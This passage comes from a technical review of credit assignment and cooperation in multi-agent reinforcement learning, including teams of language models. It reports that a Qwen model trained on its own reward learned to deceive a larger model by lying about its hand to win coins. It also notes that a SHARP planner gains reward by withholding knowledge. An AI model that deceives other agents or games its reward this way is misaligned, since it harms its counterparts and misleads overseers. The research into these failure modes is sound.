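- Pay can depend only on the team's total output, because nobody can observe individual effort.
- The payments always add up to exactly the total output.
- The best outcome, which has the highest output minus costs, requires some effort from everyone.

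Under these conditions, no way of dividing the output makes the best outcome an equilibrium, a situation where no agent can gain by changing only its own effort.

To see why, suppose that everyone is working at the best level and one agent then works slightly less, so that output falls by a small amount ε. At the best level, the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds to output, so the agent saves about ε. To deter it, the rule must cut its pay by at least that much. But nobody can tell who shirked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by about ε, or n · ε in total for n agents. The payments add up to the output, which fell by only ε, so the rule can't do this. (Border takes extra care to cover rules in which pay jumps at certain levels of output.)

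The same arithmetic applies to the two workers. Suppose the extra effort costs each worker 1.5, and the product is worth 6 if both make the effort and 4 if only one does. To deter shirking, each worker must stand to lose at least 1.5, or 3 in total, but the product loses only 2 when one shirks, so no way of dividing it, equal or unequal, deters both. If the effort cost only 0.9, equal shares would be enough, because a shirker would lose 1. The theorem doesn't allow this exception because effort varies continuously in it.

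Border shows that the problem disappears if the payments don't have to add up to the output. For example, each worker could get 2 if the product is worth 6, and nothing otherwise. A worker who shirks then loses 2 and saves 1.5. The workers get 4 in total, and the remaining 2 must go to someone else. According to Holmstrom, administering such schemes is a reason for a team to have a principal, such as an owner who doesn't do the work. This would give firms whose ownership is partly separate from labour an advantage over partnerships.

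Such a threshold would be a poor training reward, though. If one worker shirks, the other spends 1.5 by working and earns nothing, so both shirking is also an equilibrium. Agents that rarely work early in training would seldom see a reward.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found an exception for agents that dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low, can lead to the best outcome even though the payments sum to the team's output. This doesn't help with policy gradient, which trains agents to maximise their average reward regardless of risk.

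A trainer doesn't need an owner to absorb the difference, because rewards in training are only numbers. A team reward gives each worker the full 6, and difference rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total. Holmstrom's problem arises in training only if the designer divides the team's reward into shares.

Even then, the theorem doesn't cover every use of Shapley credit. It applies to the joint product because each worker's share is always half of the total. If each worker instead made a separate product and the team earned the sum, the Shapley value would credit each worker with exactly what it had produced, so the extra effort would earn the full 2. This is consistent with the theorem because the shares would depend on what each worker produced, not only on the total.

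### Averaging over absent agents instead of deleting them

In the examples so far, the trainer deletes absent agents from the team. Ben-Gal and Tong show that Shapley credit is gradient-correct if the trainer instead averages over what the absent agents might have done, a method called retention.

Let q(S) be the team's expected reward given what the agents in S actually wrote. Under retention, agent i adds q(S ∪ {i}) − q(S) to the group. If the agents in the group act at the same time, q(S) doesn't depend on agent i's action, so it is a valid baseline. q(S ∪ {i}) is the team reward averaged over what the agents outside S ∪ {i} might have written, and this averaging leaves agent i's average update unchanged. Each difference therefore has the team gradient as its average update, and so does the Shapley value, which is a weighted average of these differences with weights that add up to 1.

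With deletion, the guarantee covers only the comparison that starts from the full team, but the Shapley value also uses comparisons between smaller teams. The two earlier examples show how much this matters:

| Change in the agent's credit | Repeating a fact the team already has | Making the extra effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual change in the team's reward | 0 | +2 |
| Shapley value, absent agents deleted | +0.5 | +1 |
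| Shapley value, absent agents averaged | 0 | +2 |
| Difference reward | 0 | +2 |

When agent 1 always reports the fact, the team's expected reward is 1 whatever agent 2 does, so retention gives agent 2 no credit for repeating it. In the joint product, retention always keeps the other worker on the team, so a worker's effort raises the expected reward by 2 in every comparison.

Ben-Gal and Tong's result is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem because retention breaks two of the theorem's assumptions. First, the credit depends on each agent's own action, so the trainer knows whose effort changed the result. Second, the credits add up to the expected reward given everyone's actions minus the reward expected beforehand, instead of adding up to the output. This difference is zero on average. Suppose one worker makes the effort half the time and the other has no choice to make. The expected output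 is 5, so the first worker gets +1 with the effort and −1 without it, which accounts for the entire change of 2 in output, and the other always gets 0.

Under retention, Shapley credit therefore gives agents the same incentives as a team reward, and can improve training only by reducing noise. In the earlier example where A works 60% of the time, B works 30% of the time and one worker is enough, the variance of B's update is 0.010 with Shapley credit and 0.024 with the counterfactual baseline. A simpler signal, the expected reward given B's action alone minus the overall expected reward, has a variance of 0.005. If the trainer knows the averages exactly, this signal is never noisier than Shapley credit, so reducing noise is not a good reason to average over joining orders.

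The averages are hard to compute, so Ben-Gal and Tong propose learning them from ordinary training data. The trainer hides the outputs of a random set of agents and trains a critic to predict the team's reward from the remaining outputs. An agent's credit for joining a group is the reward the team earned minus the critic's prediction from that group's outputs. The prediction doesn't use the agent's own output, so errors in the critic add noise but don't change what the agent learns on average.

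### SHARP

Researchers had used Shapley values in multi-agent training before teams of language models became common. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a critic to predict the long-run value of groups of agents and sampled joining orders instead of using all of them. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also combined a central critic with sampled groups. A critic like this is harder to train when each action is a long text.

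*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which runs the comparison with a language-model team instead. A planner breaks a question into subtasks and sends them to workers, who search the web or run code. All agents share one model. Each agent's reward is

0.9 · team reward + 0.9 · marginal credit + 0.1 · tool score

The team reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The tool score measures whether the agent's tool calls were valid. The trainer computes a worker's marginal credit by masking what that worker returned and subtracting the resulting team reward from the original. SHARP then compares each agent's total with its totals in other rollouts of the same question.

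SHARP's marginal credit is a difference reward, even though the name stands for "Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy". SHARP makes one comparison per worker and never averages over smaller teams. If two workers find the same answer, each gets a marginal credit of 0 instead of a share of the credit. Leaving aside the tool score, a worker gets 1.8 if the team succeeds but would have failed without it, and 0.9 if the team would have succeeded anyway.

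The planner's marginal credit is a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. A planner that could answer a question alone therefore gets no marginal credit for doing so. If it withholds its knowledge and relies on a worker for the answer, the worker becomes essential and the planner's reward goes up.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP did better than MATPO, the strongest multi-agent competitor trained on a shared reward:

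| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO, shared reward | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. These are relative gains over the average competitor, and some competitors had no training. Compared with MATPO, the average gain is 1.75 points. Most of it comes from MuSiQue, where the lead is about seven or eight questions out of 200. There, marginal credit for the planner alone raised the score from 47.00 to 47.60, and credit for the workers alone raised it to 48.00.

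The extra comparisons nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. In return, the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. A full Shapley value would have required a run for every combination of workers.

The share of calls to workers with positive marginal credit rose from 11.03% before training to 12.96% after, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. After training, about 83% of calls still made no difference to whether the answer was correct. Some of these workers may have been idle, but a call also gets zero credit if another source had the same information or if the team would have failed either way.

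A worker can receive negative credit for correct work. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team answered accordingly. *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents this worker as harmful because, when its report was masked, the planner leaned towards the Democratic-Republicans, the answer the scoring favoured.

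### The contradiction audit

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests Shapley credit more directly. Most of the paper concerns when groups of agents outperform independent agents with the same token budget, but one experiment compares credit schemes on the same task.

The agents searched software documentation for contradictions. He and colleagues planted these by having a model rewrite passages to conflict with others, and kept a conflict only if four judges accepted it. Each test collection contained 20. An agent claimed a contradiction by naming two passages and quoting the conflicting text from both. The group's answer was all its members' distinct claims.

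This design makes the Shapley value easy to compute. The value of a smaller group is the score of its members' combined claims, so the trainer can evaluate all 16 subsets of a four-agent team without running any agent again. The drawback is that a claim counts as an agent's own even if the agent made it only after reading a teammate's message. He and colleagues therefore passed half of each agent's positive share to the teammates whose messages that agent cited.

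#### One run under four credit rules

He and colleagues illustrate the credit rules with a run in which there were four contradictions to find. For this example, the score adds 1/4 for each correct claim and subtracts 1/16 for each wrong one. The last column adds the difference reward, which they don't include:

| Member | Claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley value | Difference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
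| 1 | Correct claims A and B | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 2 | Correct claim A, one wrong claim | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 | −0.063 |
| 3 | Three wrong claims | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

The team reward gives member 3 as much as member 1. The Shapley value splits the credit for claim A and counts each wrong claim against the member who made it. As with duplicate facts, member 2 still gets a positive Shapley value, although the group would have scored 0.313 instead of 0.250 without its submission. Splitting the credit only reduces the incentive to copy, because a copied claim still gets half of what the original was worth, so He et al. are wrong to say that it removes the incentive.

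They didn't train on the Shapley value alone. With R as the group's score and fᵢ as the agent's Shapley share after the adjustment for citations, agent i's reward was

0.25 · R + 0.75 · N · fᵢ

Multiplying the share by the number of agents, N, keeps the average reward equal to R. If no member cited another, the three members above would get 0.91, 0.20 and −0.36. Member 3 would have got 0.11 by making no claims, so an agent that is usually wrong learns from this signal to stay silent.

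#### Results

He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 40 steps in groups of four. They used F1, which combines recall (the share of planted contradictions the group found) and precision (the share of its claims that were correct). They then tested groups of four and eight on 16 new collections. All numbers are percentages:

| Training signal | Recall, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Recall, 8 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
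| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Imitating successful runs | 7.8 | 30.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Training one member only | 5.2 | 25.6 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit mixed with team reward | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

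In counts rather than percentages, an untrained group of four made about 3.7 claims, of which 1.2 were correct. After training on own success, it made about 9 claims, of which 1.1 were correct. With the team reward it made about 11 claims, of which 1.7 were correct, and with Shapley credit it made about 3.2, of which 1.8 were correct. Even the best group found fewer than two of the 20 contradictions, so most of the improvement came from making fewer wrong claims. With eight agents, Shapley credit beat the untrained group by only 0.6 points of F1.

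Training agents on their own success more than doubled the F1 score of an agent working alone, but individual gains may not produce equal gains in a group. Several agents can find the same contradiction, which counts only once, while their wrong claims are more likely to differ and add up.

#### When is a guess worth reporting?

He and colleagues explain the results partly by how confident an agent should be before it makes a claim. Suppose the group has made r distinct claims, h of them correct, and there are t contradictions to find. F1 is then 2h/(r + t). If an agent adds a claim that is correct with probability q, the expected score becomes

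2(h + q) / (r + t + 1)

Adding a claim that is correct with probability q raises the expected F1 exactly when q > h/(r + t), which is half the current F1. If the designer scores only recall, any claim with a chance of being correct is worth making. If each wrong claim is penalized by c times the value of a correct one, a claim is worth making when q > c/(1 + c).

For an untrained group with an F1 of 10.5%, the threshold is about 5%. The group trained on the team reward made about seven more claims than the untrained group, and about 6% of these additional claims were correct, so its low precision is roughly what F1 encourages. An agent scored on its own F1 should guess even more freely, because one agent finds less than the group and so has a lower threshold.

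But this argument doesn't explain why Shapley credit did so much better than the team reward. Shapley credit averages over smaller groups, which usually have a lower F1 than the full group, so its threshold should be lower than the team reward's and agents should guess more. Noise is a more likely explanation. If a group has made four claims and one is correct, another wrong claim lowers its F1 from 8.3% to 8.0%. Under a team reward, variation in what the teammates report can easily obscure this small penalty. Shapley credit removes much of that variation and assigns the penalty to the agent that made the wrong claim. He et al. didn't test this explanation.

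In the training logs, the number of claims per run rose from 3.6 to 4.8 over the first ten steps with Shapley credit and F1, while precision fell from 25% to 20%, as expected from the threshold argument. The high precision in the main results must have developed later or in a different run.

The choice of score also had large effects. When agents trained on their own recall, claims rose from 0.8 to 36 per run and precision fell from 34% to 5%. With Shapley credit and a penalty for each wrong claim equal to half the value of a correct one, which sets the confidence threshold for making a claim at one third, precision rose from 28% to between 42% and 54%. The number of claims fell from 3.1 to between 0.8 and 1.8. The agents also held back correct findings, because the small model was rarely confident enough to meet the threshold.

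#### What the comparison leaves open

He and colleagues also tested agents that could each open only their own part of the documents. After 40 steps, Shapley credit with the citation adjustment raised F1 by 4.6 points over the untrained group (95% interval 1.1 to 8.4). After 20 steps, Shapley credit raised it by 2.5 points without the adjustment and 3.0 points with it. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from Shapley credit itself, not from passing credit along citations.

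This evidence comes from one task and one small model, and the main comparison has no confidence intervals. The task suits Shapley credit unusually well because the trainer can score any subset of claims without running the agents again. A difference reward would have been just as easy to compute and would have given no reward for copied claims, but He and colleagues didn't include one. Their results therefore support giving agents individual credit on this task, but don't show that averaging over smaller teams is better than a single comparison with the full team.

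The scores also don't measure how much of the work each agent did. A group in which two agents made accurate claims and two stayed silent could have the same precision and recall as one in which all four contributed.

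## Agents with their own rewards: exploitation and reciprocity

The credit schemes in the previous sections all start from a team reward. Agents that work for different users or companies usually have their own rewards, which can conflict. More accurate credit doesn't make such agents cooperate, because it only helps each agent learn which actions increase its own reward.

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. One common version has these payoffs:

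| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 each | 0 for agent 1, 5 for agent 2 |
| Defect | 5 for agent 1, 0 for agent 2 | 1 each |

If both agents choose at random, an agent averages 1.5 when it cooperates and 3 when it defects. With the overall average of 2.25 as the baseline, the signals are −0.75 for cooperating and +0.75 for defecting. A better baseline can't close this gap of 1.5, as in the public goods game. It only reduces the number of samples the agent needs to learn to defect.

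In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), two agents played an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each could react to the previous round. The trainer computed each agent's gradient exactly, which removed the noise of estimating it from samples. Across 50 runs, the agents still mostly learned to defect, and their average reward was close to that of permanent mutual defection.

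In a repeated game, an agent can earn more by cooperating than by defecting, but only if its partner reciprocates. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 and one that always defects earns 14. A selfish learner with such a partner should therefore learn to cooperate. At the start of training, however, partners rarely reciprocate, so both agents learn to defect, and soon neither sees enough cooperation to learn that returning it would earn more.

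### Language models in three dilemmas

Language models might resist this drift, since their earlier training has already given them fairly cooperative habits. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those in the table above. The prompt calls the actions A and B and never names the game, because the models have probably read about it.
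- **Split No-Comm.** The agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents know all the values. Each agent states how many items it wants to keep, and if they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The agents divide ten coins. Each holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message before they make their requests, and afterwards both see the hands and the requests.

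In Trust-and-Split, the agents earn most if they report their hands truthfully and the winner takes all ten coins. Each agent then averages 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5. An agent that always asks for all ten from a cooperative partner raises its own average by only 2.5, to 52.5, and lowers its partner's by 25, to 25.

Piche and colleagues trained the models with "multi-agent GRPO", in which each agent learns from its own reward. To reduce noise, they played groups of games from the same random seed, so that every game in a group had the same hands or item values. In each round, an agent's learning signal is its total reward from that round onwards, with later rounds counting slightly less, minus its average for the same quantity in the other games of the group. Subtracting this average removes the luck of the deal, which is large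 when a winning hand makes every coin worth ten times as much. It also means that each agent is compared only with itself in other games, which avoids the rivalry that comes from comparing agents within one episode.

With this signal, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started above that level and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing, whereas Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy play. The trained agents in Trust-and-Split reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

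Selfish training can also lead to deception. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. In some rounds it held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock, and told the larger model to ask for fewer coins, which it did. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both opponents ran with low reasoning effort, which probably made them easier to fool.

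### Training on the sum of both rewards

The simplest remedy is to give each agent the sum of both agents' rewards, which turns the game into one with a team reward. In Trust-and-Split, this worked almost perfectly as long as both agents had the same training. The table also includes agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method described below:

| Training signal | Average reward with a copy of itself | Average reward against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earns |
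| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

When paired with each other, agents trained on the sum earned 49.9 out of a possible 50. Against greedy agents they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. A cooperator that gave way only when it held the losing hand would have earned 25, so the trained cooperators probably gave up coins even when they held the winning hand.

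A summed reward gives an agent no reason to protect itself. If it loses 50 and its partner gains 50, its training signal stays the same. It also never meets a greedy partner during training, so it can't learn how to respond to one. A developer who controls every agent may not mind. If the agents will also deal with outsiders, the developer needs a signal that rewards cooperation only when the other side returns it.

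### LOLA: learning to influence another learner

Foerster and colleagues proposed such a signal in the paper with the exact-gradient experiment. Ordinary policy gradient treats the other agent as fixed. Their method, LOLA, takes into account that the other agent is learning too. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ their parameters. Agent 1 maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇θ₂ V₂

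This is the reward agent 1 can expect after agent 2 has taken one ordinary learning step of size η. Besides its usual gradient, agent 1's update then contains the extra term

η · (∇θ₂ V₁)ᵀ · ∇θ₁ ∇θ₂ V₂

The factor ∇θ₂ V₁ measures how changes in agent 2's behaviour would affect agent 1. The second derivative, ∇θ₁ ∇θ₂ V₂, measures how agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns. If agent 1 responds to cooperation by cooperating, agent 2 gains from cooperating, so its next learning step makes it more cooperative, which benefits agent 1. The extra term therefore reinforces reciprocity, although each agent still maximises only its own reward.

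*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes two LOLA agents that learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each usually cooperated after the other cooperated and defected after the other defected.

In LOLA, each agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without being influenced itself. LOLA can even push agents away from a stable solution they have already reached. For language models, a bigger obstacle is the computation, which according to Piche and colleagues grows with the square of the number of parameters.

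### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment achieves a similar effect without second derivatives. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that each agent tries to maximise its own reward and picks an action more often the more reward it expects from it. Agent 1 can then encourage something agent 2 did by making it pay off for agent 2 in later rounds. The training signal for agent 1 at round t is

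A₁(t) + β · γ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

- A₁(t) is agent 1's own advantage in this round, as in ordinary policy gradient.
- A₂(t) is agent 2's advantage in the same round. Multiplied by the gradient of agent 1's action, it gives the direction in which agent 1 could change its behaviour to help agent 2.
- The sum adds up agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes recent rounds count more. The sum is positive if the interaction has gone well for agent 1 so far and negative if it has gone badly.
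- β sets the weight of the whole extra term. With β = 0, the signal is the ordinary selfish one.

The extra term reinforces actions that help agent 2 if agent 1 has done well so far, and actions that hurt agent 2 if agent 1 has done badly.

#### A three-round example

Suppose both agents choose at random in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. A choice then affects only that round's payoffs, and each agent's advantage is its payoff minus 2.25. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. Both agents cooperate in round 1, agent 2 defects in round 2, and both cooperate again in round 3. Agent 1 gets these signals:

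| Round | Agent 1 and agent 2 | A₁(t) | A₂(t) | Sum over agent 1's past | Extra term | Signal for agent 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Cooperate, defect | −2.25 | +2.75 | +0.68 | +1.67 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | +0.75 | +0.75 | −1.42 | −0.96 | −0.21 |

The agents act the same way in round 3 as in round 1, but agent 1 is now penalised for cooperating. If agent 2 had cooperated in round 2, the sum over the past would have been +1.28 and agent 1's signal in round 3 would have been +1.62.

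The effect is clearer when we average over what agent 2 might do in round 3. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, agent 1's signal is +1.27 for cooperating and −1.27 for defecting. After agent 2 has defected, agent 1's signal is −2.98 for cooperating and +2.98 for defecting. The ordinary selfish signal would be −0.75 for cooperating and +0.75 for defecting in both cases.

Unlike in an ordinary update, the choice of baseline can change what the agent learns here, because the formula multiplies agent 1's past advantages by A₂(t), which depends on what agent 1 does now. Without a baseline, A₁ would be the raw payoff, which is never negative in this game. The sum over past rounds would then never be negative either, and agent 1 would never learn to retaliate. If the baseline for the past rounds is too low, the agent becomes too forgiving, and if it is too high, the agent becomes spiteful.

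Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term doesn't move agents away from a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. This avoids one of LOLA's problems. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term won't move agents out of it once they have settled there. The method probably needs agents to cooperate to some extent at the start.

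#### More than two agents

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, which adds up the extra term over all other agents. The sum over agent 1's past is the same for each of them, so the formula doesn't distinguish which agent caused a bad round. If one of four agents free rides, the signal trains the others to treat all their partners worse, including those that contributed. That may be unavoidable in a public goods game, where withholding a contribution hurts everyone equally, but where agents can choose whom to help, it punishes contributors unnecessarily.

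### What each part contributes

Piche and colleagues combined Advantage Alignment with the baseline from games that share a seed. They also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent and drew the opponent from it in half of the games. Removing one component at a time gave these average rewards, over three training runs each. The first two rows give the rewards for fully greedy and fully cooperative play (the cooperative figures for the splitting games follow from their rules):

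| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy play | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Full cooperation | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.38 | 41.34 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.45 | 29.04 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.27 | 26.96 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.72 | 42.12 |

Without the alignment term, the agents became greedy in every game, even though they still had the group baseline and the buffer.

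Removing the group baseline did not change the results in the prisoner's dilemma, because that game has no random deal and all games already count as sharing a seed. In Trust-and-Split, the reward fell from 41.34 to 26.96, close to the 29.04 for agents without the alignment term. Agents without the alignment term learned to be greedy, while those without the group baseline hardly learned anything and stayed close to the untrained model. An auditor who looked only at the average reward couldn't tell these two failures apart.

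The buffer made the difference in Split No-Comm, where agents that trained only against their latest version became greedy. It didn't help in Trust-and-Split.

#### How well the trained agents reciprocate

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperates. Against one that always defects, they lost only the first round. In Split No-Comm, they earned 82.0 against a greedy agent, which earned 86.5. An agent that always cooperates earned 68.3 against the greedy agent, which earned 141.7. Piche and colleagues also tried prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games.

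The trained agents take some advantage of partners that never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 while an unconditional cooperator earned 102.7. This is expected from the method, since each agent still maximises its own reward and an unconditional cooperator gives it no reason to hold back.

In another test, Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The same kind of training had led to deception against GPT-OSS-120B, but here it led to cooperation because cooperating was the agent's best response. A developer who controls only one side of an interaction may therefore be able to influence what the other side learns.

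#### Failed runs

Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 isn't typical of either group. Two runs in Split No-Comm also stayed at the greedy level, and one in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable.

Piche and colleagues attribute the bad runs to a growing gap between the probabilities that the model assigned to its text while playing and those that the trainer used in the update. The model's language then deteriorated, and its output often did not follow the required format. These runs may therefore reflect unstable training more than the incentives.

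The method also didn't transfer to another model. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. They didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, so the method might still work with better ones.

The weight β also needs tuning for each game. Piche and colleagues used 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. If β is too small, the agents become greedy. If it is too large, the signal can reward two agents for harming each other. An agent can then raise the extra term by doing badly itself, because its negative past results multiplied by a loss for the other agent give a positive number.

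### Help that nobody sees

An agent can only reciprocate help that it knows about. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study a task where the help is hidden. Two agents move around a small grid that has one key and a locked door for each agent. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn another 1 if both doors are open within 150 steps. To earn that shared reward, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the squares next to it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there.

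The agents' interests don't conflict in this task. An agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key, and doing so can raise its own total reward from 0.5 to 1.5. Even so, agents trained with any of the nine methods that Malenfant and Richards tested ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. The nine included COMA, QMIX, multi-agent PPO and plain policy gradient.

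Early in training, dropping the key rarely increases an agent's reward. An agent that drops it before reaching its own door loses 0.5. Dropping it afterwards increases the reward only if the other agent finds the key and the right door in time, which an untrained agent seldom does. The agent therefore learns to hold on to the key, so its partner gets no practice using it.

In the 2025 preprint by Malenfant and Richards, agents trained with value decomposition or QMIX stopped dropping the key. Agents trained with multi-agent PPO opened their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Agents trained with COMA dropped it occasionally but still didn't succeed together, which Malenfant and Richards attribute to the counterfactual baseline making the training loss extremely negative.

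Telling each agent whether it held the key and whether its door was open didn't help. Telling it its own last action did help, but only with plain policy gradient. Because the agents had a memory, they could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. COMA, QMIX and multi-agent PPO still failed with the same information. Malenfant and Richards suspect that PPO's limit on policy changes is part of the reason, but they haven't established this. A more sophisticated credit method therefore won't necessarily do as well as a simple one.

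#### The correction term

Plain policy gradient succeeded often but erratically, so Malenfant and Richards added a correction inspired by LOLA. Let J_c be the part of the expected reward that comes from opening both doors. Agent j's update becomes the usual policy gradient plus

∇θⱼ ∇θᵢ J_c · Ψⱼ, where Ψⱼ = 1 / E[log πⱼ]

As in LOLA, the second derivative describes how one agent's learning changes what the other can gain. The factor Ψⱼ scales this derivative according to how certain agent j is of its action at the end of the episode. A simpler version, "self-correction", uses only the agent's own policy and parameters, so it needs no access to the other agent, but the trainer must know which part of the reward is shared.

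The derivation moves a gradient from the log-probability to the reward, but the two expressions are not equal in general, so the case for the correction rests on the experiments. With long enough training, plain policy gradient also reached a fairly high success rate, so the correction's main benefit was stability. Self-correction gave the steadiest results, while LOLA reached a similar typical success rate but varied more.

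#### When sharing a network gets in the way

Parameter sharing can also undermine cooperation. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All 900 shared one network, trained with a form of Q-learning. When the agents explored more, cooperation collapsed, and it stayed low after exploration ended. The network's representations of cooperative and uncooperative situations had become hard to tell apart.

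Dividing the agents into ten groups with separate networks reduced the problem, although the payoffs were the same. This suggests that the incentive to defect was only part of the cause. The result may not carry over to language models, which see far more of the situation than these agents did. (Each agent saw only five past actions, its own and its neighbours'.)

### Cooperation without access to others' rewards

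Training on summed rewards requires knowing the other agents' rewards, and Advantage Alignment requires knowing their advantages. A developer who trains all the agents has this information, but companies whose agents meet in a market probably won't share it. Three papers from 2026 explore ways to train agents without this information.

#### Choosing partners

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, change who plays with whom but not the training signal. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns b if its partner cooperates and an extra c whenever it defects. They prove that when agents learn by ordinary policy gradient on their own rewards, a large population ends in pure defection on average if partners always stay together or always separate.

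The outcome can change under a rule called "out-for-tat", in which two agents stay together only if both cooperated. For an agent that plays two rounds, the average benefit of cooperating is

b · Var − 2c

where Var is the variance of the cooperation rate across the population. The agent gives up c in each round, which accounts for the 2c. In return, cooperating in the first round lets it keep a partner that has just cooperated, and such a partner is more cooperative than average. How much more depends on how widely the agents differ. If all of them cooperate equally often, there is no better partner to keep.

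If b is 3, c is 0.1, and half the agents cooperate 90% of the time while the other half cooperate 10% of the time, the variance in cooperation rates is 0.16 and the benefit is +0.28, so policy gradient increases cooperation. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is 0 and the benefit is −0.2. The variance can't exceed 0.25, so the two-round condition can hold only if b is more than 8c. (Russell and colleagues write 4c, which doesn't match their formula.) The condition is easier to meet in longer interactions.

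A rule that keeps two agents paired only if both defected works equally well over two rounds. Under this rule, an agent that defects risks staying paired with another defector.

Noise can help cooperation emerge. Russell and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the updates more random, which made the agents differ and allowed a group of cooperators to form even when all agents started identical. One of their simulations began with a variance of 0.05, for which the formula gives −0.05, but cooperators still emerged, presumably for the same reason. A baseline that reduced this noise might therefore make cooperation less likely.

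Even in the successful simulations, a group of defectors remained alongside the cooperators. The designer imposed the rule in these simulations, and it works only if agents can leave and find new partners, so a fixed team of four can't use it.

#### Judging others by one's own experience

Mohamed and colleagues, whose work on social preferences came up earlier, let each agent estimate the other agents' rewards. An agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies that model to what the other agents see and do, and uses the predictions in place of their true rewards.

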